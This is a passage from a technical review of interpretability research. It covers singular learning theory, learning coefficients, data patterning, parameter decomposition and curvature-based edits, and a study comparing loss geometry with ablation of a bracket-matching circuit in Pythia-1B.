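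A better test of location would be to continue training from the original model, so that each head keeps its identity. Researchers could shift the data by about 1% and compare the change in each of the 16 heads with the change that χ predicts. If the changes matched, the choice of text alone would be hard to defend as the explanation.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment used a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which small transformers classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, such as (()()). Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, including ))((. The training set leaves out every string on which the rules disagree, so accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network has learned. It is near 1 for Nested and near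 0 for Equal-Count.

When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. With n training examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC changes the odds by a factor of n, which is 200,000 here. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other's. Their response matrix has only two rows, one for each solution, with all the network's weights free to vary. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the best way to favour Nested is to weight each string by

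χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested)

They measured 1,024 training strings and compared the average susceptibilities of three networks that had learned Nested with those of three that had learned Equal-Count. Instead of applying the formula directly, they inspected the strings with the largest gaps and described two types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. More of them should raise Nested's LLC.
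- "Almost equal" strings have two too many parentheses of one kind, and closing parentheses are ahead in the running count at least as often as opening ones. More of them should raise Equal-Count's LLC.

Both rules reject both types of string. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type, replaced other incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. They also estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data.

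| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings learned Equal-Count. This is more impressive than the induction result because the added strings don't demonstrate the desired behaviour. Both rules give these strings the same label, and it isn't obvious that almost-nested strings would steer a network away from Nested.

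Still, someone who understood the two rules might have chosen the same strings without the LLC measurements. Almost-equal and almost-nested strings both miss an equal count by two, the smallest possible margin. An almost-equal string usually also breaks the nesting rule for long stretches, so it is easy to reject by checking the order. This check is less helpful for an almost-nested string, which obeys the nesting rule until the last two characters. An experiment that chose strings by this reasoning would show whether the LLC measurements added anything. Either way, the measurements cover the whole network and don't identify the heads that carry out each rule.

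The theory also fits this experiment only loosely. If a solution has zero loss on every string, changing how common the strings are affects the low-loss volume but not the exponent, so the exact learning coefficient stays the same. The changes in the table must therefore come from the estimator's finite temperature, and the factor of n in the odds doesn't strictly apply to them. The networks also don't behave like samples from a posterior with such extreme odds, since some learned Nested and others Equal-Count on the original data. Unless the two LLCs are almost equal, something else, such as the random starting weights, must also affect which solution a network learns.

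### Where the linear approximation fails

The almost-equal strings were meant to favour Nested by raising Equal-Count's LLC. They did favour Nested, but by lowering its LLC instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation to hold. The changes were large. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings, but more than a third of the incorrect examples in the modified dataset.

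The selection method could also explain the discrepancy. A string can have a large gap because it raises Equal-Count's LLC or because it lowers Nested's, and choosing by the gap doesn't distinguish the two. If the almost-equal strings already had negative susceptibilities for both solutions, which could be checked by looking at each susceptibility separately, then the linear theory predicted the fall correctly.

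In the language model, the response levelled off, whereas a linear response would have kept growing. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 tripled PC2's share of the variance, but raising it from 1 to 4 reduced that share. The higher multipliers mainly made the heads' response to repeated sequences appear sooner, and only slightly increased its final size. Elliott and Murfet therefore treat the formula as a guide to the direction of a change in the data, and the strength of the change as a setting to tune.

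### A larger test with a simpler baseline

In the study of the 9-billion-weight reward model, Wang and colleagues did apply the pseudo-inverse. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and the researchers tried to correct this using the losses on three types of benchmark question. The better answer is longer or more formatted in "Easy" questions, plainer in "Hard" questions, and similar in style to the worse answer in "Normal" questions. Over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard questions but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy ones.

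This study did include a simple baseline, which reweighted the training pairs using only the difference in length between the two answers. The comparison comes from one training run of each kind, with changes in percentage points:

| Method | Hard | Easy | RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning | +12.2 | −13.6 | −1.5 |
| Length only | +30.0 | −41.3 | −9.4 |

Patterning was much less destructive than the baseline, so its data weights contain more than a preference for short answers. But Wang and colleagues matched the baseline to the scale of patterning's weights instead of tuning it, and they acknowledge that a gentler baseline might do better. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing patterning's settings, so that benchmark isn't a fully independent check.

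The linear approximation was again used far outside the range where it is valid. The changes it predicted in the benchmark losses were about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the training pairs received negative weights. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the labels of the better and worse answers. They describe the method's success at this strength as an experimental finding that the theory doesn't guarantee.

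The data weights also helped explain a failure. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, accuracy on the Easy versions fell by 44.1 points. Patterning had given unusually low weights to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this had contributed to the fall. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by only 13.3 points. This is a successful causal prediction about training examples, though not about components.

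Data weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked in other models of the same family, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller one and 13.6 in a larger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reusing the data weights avoids repeating the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The transfer within the family also suggests that much of what the data weights capture depends on the data and on what related models learn from it, rather than on how any one network arranges its parts.

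## Can directions that leave the loss unchanged be used to find new components?

Researchers must choose an attention head before they can measure its rLLC or susceptibility. Another line of work uses the geometry of the loss to propose candidate components. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, began this work with *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that degeneracy hides a network's structure, because many of the numbers in its weights have no effect on what it computes. A description without those numbers might be easier to understand.

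They adapt the LLC for this purpose in two ways. First, they replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the trained one. The trained weights are always at a minimum of this loss, and it distinguishes networks that have the same training loss but make different mistakes. Second, they measure how low-loss volume scales at a chosen threshold ε rather than in the limit as ε goes to zero. They call twice the result the effective parameter count. How to choose ε remains an open problem.

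### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network's internal activity that make its weights degenerate. To illustrate all three, suppose two ReLU neurons have outputs h₁ and h₂, and a unit in the next layer receives ah₁ + bh₂.

| Source | Example | Change to the weights that has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly dependent activations | h₂ = 2h₁ on every training input | Raise a by 2 and lower b by 1 |
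| Linearly dependent gradients | Both neurons are always on, and later layers use only h₁ + h₂ | Raise a weight into neuron 1 and lower the matching weight into neuron 2 equally |
| Synchronised ReLUs | Both neurons are on for exactly the same inputs | Add neuron 2's incoming weights to neuron 1's, and lower b by a |

When h₂ = 2h₁, a unit in the next layer with weights a and b on these activations receives (a + 2b)h₁, so changing a and b while keeping a + 2b fixed leaves the loss unchanged. This holds separately for each unit in the next layer, so a single dependence creates as many of these directions as that layer has units.

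With dependent gradients, by contrast, the two neurons may carry different information, but the rest of the network depends only on their sum. This gives one free direction for each input to the neurons. In general, though, dependent gradients guarantee only that the loss has zero curvature along these directions, not that it is constant.

Synchronised neurons can compensate for changes in each other because they always switch on together. After the change in the table, neuron 1 outputs h₁ + h₂, and the lower value of b cancels the extra h₂. If the neurons responded to different inputs, neuron 1 would switch on or off incorrectly for some inputs.

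The same reasoning applies to attention heads that always attend to the same positions. In Pythia-1B, two such heads would generally have 131,072 free directions beyond the 65,536 that each has on its own. This would be a geometric reason to treat the pair as one unit, even though they are separate heads in the architecture.

### Removing the irrelevant directions

The interaction basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues propose in the same paper, removes the first two kinds of degeneracy. It describes each layer's activations using new directions instead of individual neurons. To find them, it first applies PCA, drops directions in which the activations never vary, and rescales the others to have a variance of 1. It then measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to each direction, rotates the directions to separate these responses, and drops any that have no effect on the outputs.

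For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and the rest of the network uses only 0.01h₁ + h₂. PCA keeps both directions and ranks h₁ first because it accounts for 99% of the variance. The interaction basis keeps one feature, 0.01h₁ + h₂.

The method approximates the Hessian with an approach taken from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique developed to make training more efficient. It treats the curvature for each weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, one describing the incoming activations and the other the gradients, and ignores curvature that involves more than one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

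### Does modularity make a network more degenerate?

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that modular networks tend to have a lower learning coefficient. Free directions can interfere with each other, as in the loss u²v². But if two modules never exchange information, free directions in one can't interfere with free directions in the other.

Real modules do exchange information, and each connection between them restricts how freely their weights can move. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that a connection with weight w adds a restriction proportional to log(w/√ε), and that connections weaker than √ε add none. With ε = 0.0001, the cutoff is 0.01. Two connections of 0.1 are each 10 times the cutoff, so together they restrict the modules as much as a single connection of 1, which is 100 times the cutoff. One can therefore look for modules by dividing the network so that the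 sum of these logarithms across the boundaries is as small as possible.

As its proposers point out, the argument holds the weights connecting the modules fixed, and letting them vary could change the comparison. Non-modular solutions might also be much more common. So even if modular solutions are more degenerate, training won't necessarily find them.

### Testing the Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the method that takes less computation. This version measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output, which is yet another meaning of "local". It starts at the last layer and works backwards, so each layer's directions depend on those already chosen for the layer after it.

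The output is a graph of directions, or features, joined by weighted connections. To test whether the features interact sparsely, the researchers removed as many connections as possible, weakest first, without letting performance fall below a set level. They compared the result with PCA, which ignores a feature's effect on later layers.

| Network | Performance to maintain | Connections needed, compared with PCA |
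|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, attention layer | 99.9% accuracy | Fewer in all five runs |
| Modular addition, MLP layer | 99.9% accuracy | Fewer in three of five runs |
| Image classifier | Within 0.1 percentage points of original accuracy | Fewer in every layer and all five runs |
| TinyStories-1M | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | Fewer in attention and MLP layers |
| GPT2-small | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results |

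The modular addition results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers tested a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. A clean feature should represent just one of the wave frequencies that such networks use. Across five runs, 74 of the leading features met this standard in the new basis and 68 in the PCA basis, but without one of those runs, PCA led 63 to 61. The new basis was better at leaving out features that did nothing. In the middle layer, the researchers counted about 14 of these with PCA and three with their method.

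The clearest success came from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures in ten categories. In each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer ranked a random vehicle and a random animal in the right order about 93% of the time, nearly as often as the whole network did. Setting this feature to the average value for each image's correct group raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. A rise is unsurprising because the intervention supplies part of the answer, but accuracy would not have improved if later layers used the direction for something else.

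The method didn't produce anything comparable in language models. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million weights, the first four features of one layer represented a token's position in the text, but PCA found the same kind of features. A random sample of the other features made little sense. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis, but the remaining graph was too dense to interpret, and they found no evidence of modules.

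Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their main assumption was wrong. The method can find no more features than a layer has dimensions, but language models may represent many more through superposition, with each feature active on only a few inputs. In the two-dimensional toy model of superposition, for example, no two directions can separate all the features.

Superposition is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The second step also used only about 500,000 tokens for GPT2-small, compared with 10 million for TinyStories-1M, where the results were better. The researchers didn't repeat the test with more data because they thought even a similar improvement would leave the graph too dense to be useful.

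### Separating memorisation by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied K-FAC directly to a network's weights. They divided the weight matrices of MLP blocks into simple pieces and ranked the pieces by curvature. Each piece combines one direction in the matrix's incoming activations with one direction in the gradients at its output. Each direction has a value, and the piece's curvature is the product of the two values. If the activation directions have values of 5 and 0.1 and the gradient directions have values of 10 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 50, 5, 1 and 0.1.

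They expected memorised text to depend on pieces with low curvature, although earlier studies had linked memorisation to high curvature. The difference comes from averaging over examples. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples, and each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the other examples' directions. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. If every example instead has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, the average there is 1.

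To test this, Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature pieces from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model with seven billion weights, keeping enough pieces to retain 60% of the total curvature. They compared this edit with one based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks pieces by their size in the weight matrix, regardless of the loss. They also compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

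| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature and SVD edits also suppressed quotations that were not used to tune them. But SVD did almost as well as curvature, so this comparison gives little evidence that the loss landscape was necessary. Curvature had a clearer advantage in smaller models. The one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 still reproduced 28% of quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after SVD. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its training images. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after SVD.

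The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. The 7B model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions that required remembered facts, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on the relation between companies and their chief executives, but hardly changed on common relations, such as a country and its largest city.

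These results suggest that discarding a network's nearly flat directions may be a risky way to simplify it. A direction can have little effect on the average loss because the network never uses it, or because it stores something that matters for only a few inputs. Merullo and colleagues caution that the low-curvature pieces could include precise machinery for arithmetic as well as memorised answers. Their method separates broad groups of pieces rather than circuits, since one group affects arithmetic, facts and quotations at once.

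### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition, another successor to the interaction basis, looks for directions in weight space that are essential on some inputs and unimportant on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. This fact might involve many neurons in several layers but could still correspond to a single direction. Removing that direction should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact.

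Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), divides a network's weights into pieces, each of which can extend across every layer. Training adjusts the pieces to meet three requirements:

- Added together, they should equal the original weights.
- A small number of them should reproduce the network's output on any given input. The program uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter, then runs the network with only those.
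- Each piece should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and so use few independent directions.

Together, these requirements approximate the shortest description of how the network processes each input. They also connect APD to degeneracy, because a piece the network doesn't need on some inputs is a degenerate direction for those inputs. The data-refined LLC measures degeneracy on a dataset the researcher chooses, while APD has to find both the direction and the inputs on which it is flat.

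APD recovered most of the known structure in three kinds of toy model. In a toy model of superposition that compressed five features into two dimensions, it found one piece for each feature, while SVD could have found at most two pieces. APD's pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too small. A second network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and APD found a piece for each function even though the functions shared neurons. When Braun and colleagues spread the neurons over two layers, APD still found pieces that crossed the layers, but more of them combined two functions.

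These tests come closer to discovery than scoring attention heads does, because Braun and colleagues didn't specify where one function ended and another began. But they knew the right answer and often needed extensive tuning to reach it. A full set of pieces also needs many times the memory of the original network, so they considered APD suitable only for toy models.

### From toy models to a language model

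A 2025 successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses less memory because each of its pieces is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. It also replaces gradient estimates with random, partial ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work with such methods identified induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task, and extends the approach to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

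Their version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), trains a second network to rate the importance of every piece at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece rated 0.3 can have any strength between 0.3 and 1, and the model's predictions should stay the same for every allowed combination. Training uses both random combinations and combinations optimised to change the predictions as much as possible.

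This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD must rate both as important. Geometrically, VPD looks for a whole region of weight space where the predictions for one input stay the same.

VPD produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces reproduce the original model as the share of the original training computation needed to reach the same loss.

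| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces rated above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If the unimportant pieces had no effect, removing them would not raise the loss. The decomposition is also vulnerable to a search for harmful combinations. After 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but agree that the decomposition is not robust at that level.

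Encouragingly, the number of active pieces doesn't depend much on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the limit from half to four times its usual value, the count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different measure. By contrast, transcoders, small networks that imitate MLP blocks using a list of features, use more features whenever researchers allow more. Under the usual training methods, VPD also needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

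The pieces VPD found suggest that attention divides into components differently from how the architecture divides it into heads. The model has a typical previous-token head in its second layer, but several other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD found one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix that together produce this behaviour in all of these heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been substantial. Removing the query piece alone also greatly reduced this attention, whereas removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

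This result matters for methods such as the rLLC, which usually treat each head as a separate component. However, VPD may be somewhat biased toward pieces that span several heads. A piece counts the same whether it covers one head or six, which favours combining similar mechanisms in different heads when they use the same information from the residual stream. The ablations show that the pair controls the behaviour, but not that the model has a single mechanism instead of several similar ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also found the pair by looking for a behaviour they already knew about, starting with the largest pieces.

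### Do these methods use a global quantity?

Like SLT, the methods for finding candidate components deal with degeneracy, but none of them calculates a learning coefficient or a basin volume.

| Approach | What it measures | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Effective parameter count | How low-loss volume scales at a chosen threshold | Whole network |
| Interaction basis, original and local | Variation in activations and their effect on later layers | One layer at a time |
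| Merullo and colleagues' edit | Approximate curvature, averaged over the data | One weight matrix at a time |
| APD and VPD | Description length and the effects of removing pieces | Individual inputs, across the network |

Only the effective parameter count is a global quantity in the same sense as the LLC. It motivates the interaction basis but is not part of the procedure. It can't identify candidate parts by itself, but it could help evaluate candidates found by another method. APD's measure of simplicity depends on how a mechanism is divided between layers, and Braun and colleagues speculate that some version of the weight-refined LLC could avoid this problem.

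Researchers could also use the effective parameter count to test whether a decomposition has removed all the degeneracy. In their original paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description with no redundancy would need exactly that many parameters. VPD's description is compact at each token, where it uses only a few pieces, but not in total. Its roughly 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. To measure the remaining redundancy, researchers would need an accurate absolute value for the effective parameter count, which current LLC estimates for transformers can't provide.

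## Do loss geometry and circuits agree in a billion-parameter language model?

The clearest results so far come from small models, and earlier studies of large models had no independently identified circuit to compare with the loss geometry. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published such a comparison for Pythia-1B. They identified the components the model uses to match brackets, then measured the loss geometry of all 144 heads and MLP blocks at its 154 public checkpoints.

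### The bracket-matching circuit

Each input is a string of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), with two or four types of bracket. A closing bracket must match the type of the last bracket still open. A simple algorithm can match the brackets using a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses its last entry when one closes. Researchers can calculate the exact contents of the stack at every position and check whether the network represents them.

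Pythia-1B is only moderately good at this task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit using ablation, attention patterns, path patching and probes (simple models trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations). The circuit has 26 components in five stages. Layers are numbered from zero.

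| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | MLP block and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLP blocks in layers 1 to 5, and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of the last open bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Convert that type to a closing bracket | MLP block in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 |

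To validate the circuit, they found directions in the residual stream that represent the stack and the answer, and removed those directions from the components' outputs on new strings. Removing the stack directions cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the answer directions cut accuracy to 39.3%.

This is strong evidence, but the account of the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers restricted 24 components to directions with a known meaning, the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket over a random wrong one. It kept 90% when they used principal components with no known meaning instead.

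### Why geometry and ablation might agree

Changing the weights of one component is equivalent to intervening on its output. If a slight change to an attention head's weights changes its output, copying the new output into the original network gives the later layers exactly the same inputs as the weight change does, so the network makes the same predictions.

Zero ablation is equivalent to a weight change, because setting a head's output weights to zero removes its output. Loss geometry and ablation are therefore both ways to study what Ji and colleagues call the response map, the function from a component's weights to the model's predictions. Geometry describes small moves from the trained weights in every direction, while zero ablation is a large move in one direction.

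The shared map doesn't guarantee that a component's learning coefficient will match its ablation effect. The researchers prove that, under a condition on the map's derivatives, the coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the weights affect the predictions. It doesn't depend on how strong those effects are. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with mean s × w and variance 1, and the trained weight w is 1. Setting w to zero gives a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and 50 when s is 10, but the learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases.

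### Four measures of a component

The study compares four geometric measures with ablation. All of them use the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions, so the trained weights are always at a minimum. It also measures each weight change relative to the typical weight size in the same matrix.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fisher trace | Half the total curvature over all the component's weight directions |
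| Gain Fisher | The curvature when only the strength of the component's output changes |
| Large-temperature count | Roughly half the number of directions with a curvature above one millionth |
| Quartic coefficient | How much faster or slower than a parabola the divergence rises |

The large-temperature count is the closest of these to a learning coefficient. It is the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss, ½ Σ tμ/(1 + tμ), with t = 1,000,000. Despite its name, it uses a large inverse temperature, which makes it sensitive to very slight curvature.

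The Fisher trace can change a lot while the count barely changes. If later layers become twice as sensitive to a head's output, every curvature quadruples, and so do the Fisher trace, the gain Fisher and, approximately, the effect of ablating the head. But a direction whose curvature rises from 0.01 to 0.04 adds about 0.5 to the count both before and after the change.

### Curvature explains almost all the local geometry

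To measure the geometry only where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size.

Inside this region, the Fisher information was almost enough to predict the LLC estimate. When the weights moved by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average divergence matched the Fisher prediction to within 0.04% in the median case, and the quartic term contributed about 0.03% of the LLC estimate at t = 10,000. When the weights moved by 40%, estimates for some MLP blocks were 30% to 60% above the Fisher prediction, but the weights in those blocks were then outside the region.

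In the two-layer model, comparing the rLLC with the Hessian trace did not settle whether the rLLC detects anything beyond curvature. In Pythia-1B, it detects almost nothing beyond curvature while the predictions stay the same. This doesn't mean that all curvature measures are equivalent, because the Fisher matrix contains much more information than its trace.

The study also did not find a definite number of constrained directions. The count kept growing as t increased, whereas it would have leveled off if each direction were either clearly constrained or completely free. Each tenfold increase in t multiplied the count by about four up to t = 10⁶, then by 6.7 and 8.4 in the next two steps. At these median rates, a head with a Fisher trace of 0.05 would have a count of about 2,150 at t = 10⁶ and 121,000 at t = 10⁸. There is no particular reason to treat either number as the head's learning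 coefficient.

This agrees with part of Dmitry Vaintrob's objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that real networks may have no clear gap between directions that matter and directions that don't. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a similar dependence on settings in small networks, where the LLC estimate for a single trained model varied log-linearly with the stiffness of the spring that holds the sampler near the trained weights.

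### Does geometry change along with a component's role?

For each component, Ji and colleagues compared the change in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in the KL divergence from zero ablation. They used partial rank correlations, which compare the ordering of two sets of numbers after removing what other variables explain. They controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and also for the Fisher trace when testing the other measures. The table gives medians.

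| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Compared with the model's median ablation curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | – |

To test whether a measure is specific to its component, the last column replaces the component's own ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model. The Fisher trace matched the median curve almost as well, so most of its agreement with ablation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Some of the agreement is specific to the component, since for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own ablation curve better than it typically matched other components' curves.

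A change in a component's Fisher trace can come from the component's own weights, the layers before it or the layers after it. Hybrid models that combine parts of two checkpoints were used to divide each change among these three sources. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. The late rise in the Fisher trace came mainly from changes in the components' inputs, and changes in their own weights alone would have lowered it. The curve for one component can therefore rise because of learning elsewhere in the network.

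The large-temperature count is more specific to its component, but it hardly tracks the importance of components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the trace but not the count, as with the more sensitive later layers. The correlation was 0.10 for circuit heads and 0.48 for other heads, so the difference doesn't come only from comparing heads with MLP blocks.

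This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the learning coefficient to monitor circuits, because the measure closest to it is least informative about the components with a known role. The count's correlation across all components also depends on the temperature, falling from 0.40 to 0.10 when t was 1,000 instead of a million. This may be partly because the count is closer to the Fisher trace at the lower value, and the comparison controls for the Fisher trace.

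### Is gain Fisher's agreement built in?

Gain Fisher agrees with ablation far better than the other measures do, but largely because of how it is defined. Let K(g) be the KL divergence after multiplying a component's output by 1 + g. Gain Fisher is the curvature of K at g = 0, and the ablation effect is K(−1). If K were an exact parabola, every ablation effect would be half the gain Fisher, and the correlation would be 1.

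The correlation of 0.97 (0.98 when comparing levels instead of changes) therefore measures how well a parabola fitted to tiny changes in the output predicts the effect of removing it. An accurate prediction was not guaranteed, because other components could have compensated once the output became weak enough. The prediction was less accurate for circuit components, with a correlation of 0.80.

Gain Fisher measures curvature along a single direction in the space of a head's roughly 2.1 million weights. Zero ablation follows the same direction, so gain Fisher is in effect a small version of ablation. Its ability to predict full ablation is useful, but it is weak evidence that learning theory can find a network's parts. When Ji and colleagues controlled for gain Fisher, the Fisher trace's correlation with ablation fell from 0.51 to 0.07, so the rest of the trace had almost no relationship with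 the ablation effect.

Gain Fisher implicitly uses zero as the replacement value for a component's output, because turning the output down moves it toward zero. This is true even though gain Fisher is presented as a way to measure a component's role without choosing a replacement value. A version that moved the output toward its average would use a different direction and could rank the components differently.

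### Redundant heads

The eight heads in layer 0 partly substitute for one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the heads substituted for one another much less. Removing all eight then lowered the preference by 1.56, and the individual effects added up to 1.33.

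The sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.71 between changes, but the summed traces had a correlation of only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight heads together. Ji and colleagues had predicted this failure, because measuring one head with the other seven intact can't show what happens when all eight are missing.

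Measuring the heads together didn't solve the problem. On a quadratic loss, the joint LLC estimate is lower than the sum of the separate estimates when changes in different heads can compensate for each other. The joint estimate was 5.8% lower at the end of training but only 2.1% lower at step 32,000, when ablation showed much more redundancy, and that 2.1% difference is small enough to be sampling error.

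Geometry and ablation seem to detect different kinds of overlap here. If one part backs up another, as in the earlier example of the loss u²v², there is no curvature to measure, but removing both parts still does damage.

### Interactions between pairs

Ji and colleagues also measured a higher-order interaction term, because curvature alone can't show whether changing one component alters the network's response to another. They calculated this term for 43 pairs of components in the circuit and 43 control pairs by slightly scaling both components' outputs at once. They then compared it with the part of the effect of ablating both components together that their separate responses couldn't explain.

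On three new sets of strings, the median partial correlation for circuit pairs was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The result is repeatable but very weak, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in rank. Small changes in scale are good predictors of the effect of removing one component, but poor predictors of how two components interact when both are removed.

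### Agreement falls on natural text

Ji and colleagues also tested whether LLC estimates rank the components in the same order as zero ablation at the final checkpoint. They used an exact sampling method instead of SGLD and kept the weights close to their trained values. On artificial bracket strings, the rank correlation was 0.64 overall (0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads.

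The estimates also had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the Fisher trace on both kinds of text, so at this temperature the test effectively compares ablation with total curvature.

The natural-text result has several possible explanations:

- **Little data.** The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.
- **A different circuit.** The researchers identified the circuit only on artificial strings. The stack directions do matter in natural text, where removing them cut accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, but other components may contribute more there.
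- **The choice of units.** When every weight varied by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its matrix's typical size, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

The estimates' sensitivity to units is a serious problem. A smooth change of coordinates doesn't alter an exact learning coefficient, but changing the units and scale here more than tripled the correlation on natural text. Agreement was lower on natural text than on artificial strings in both versions.

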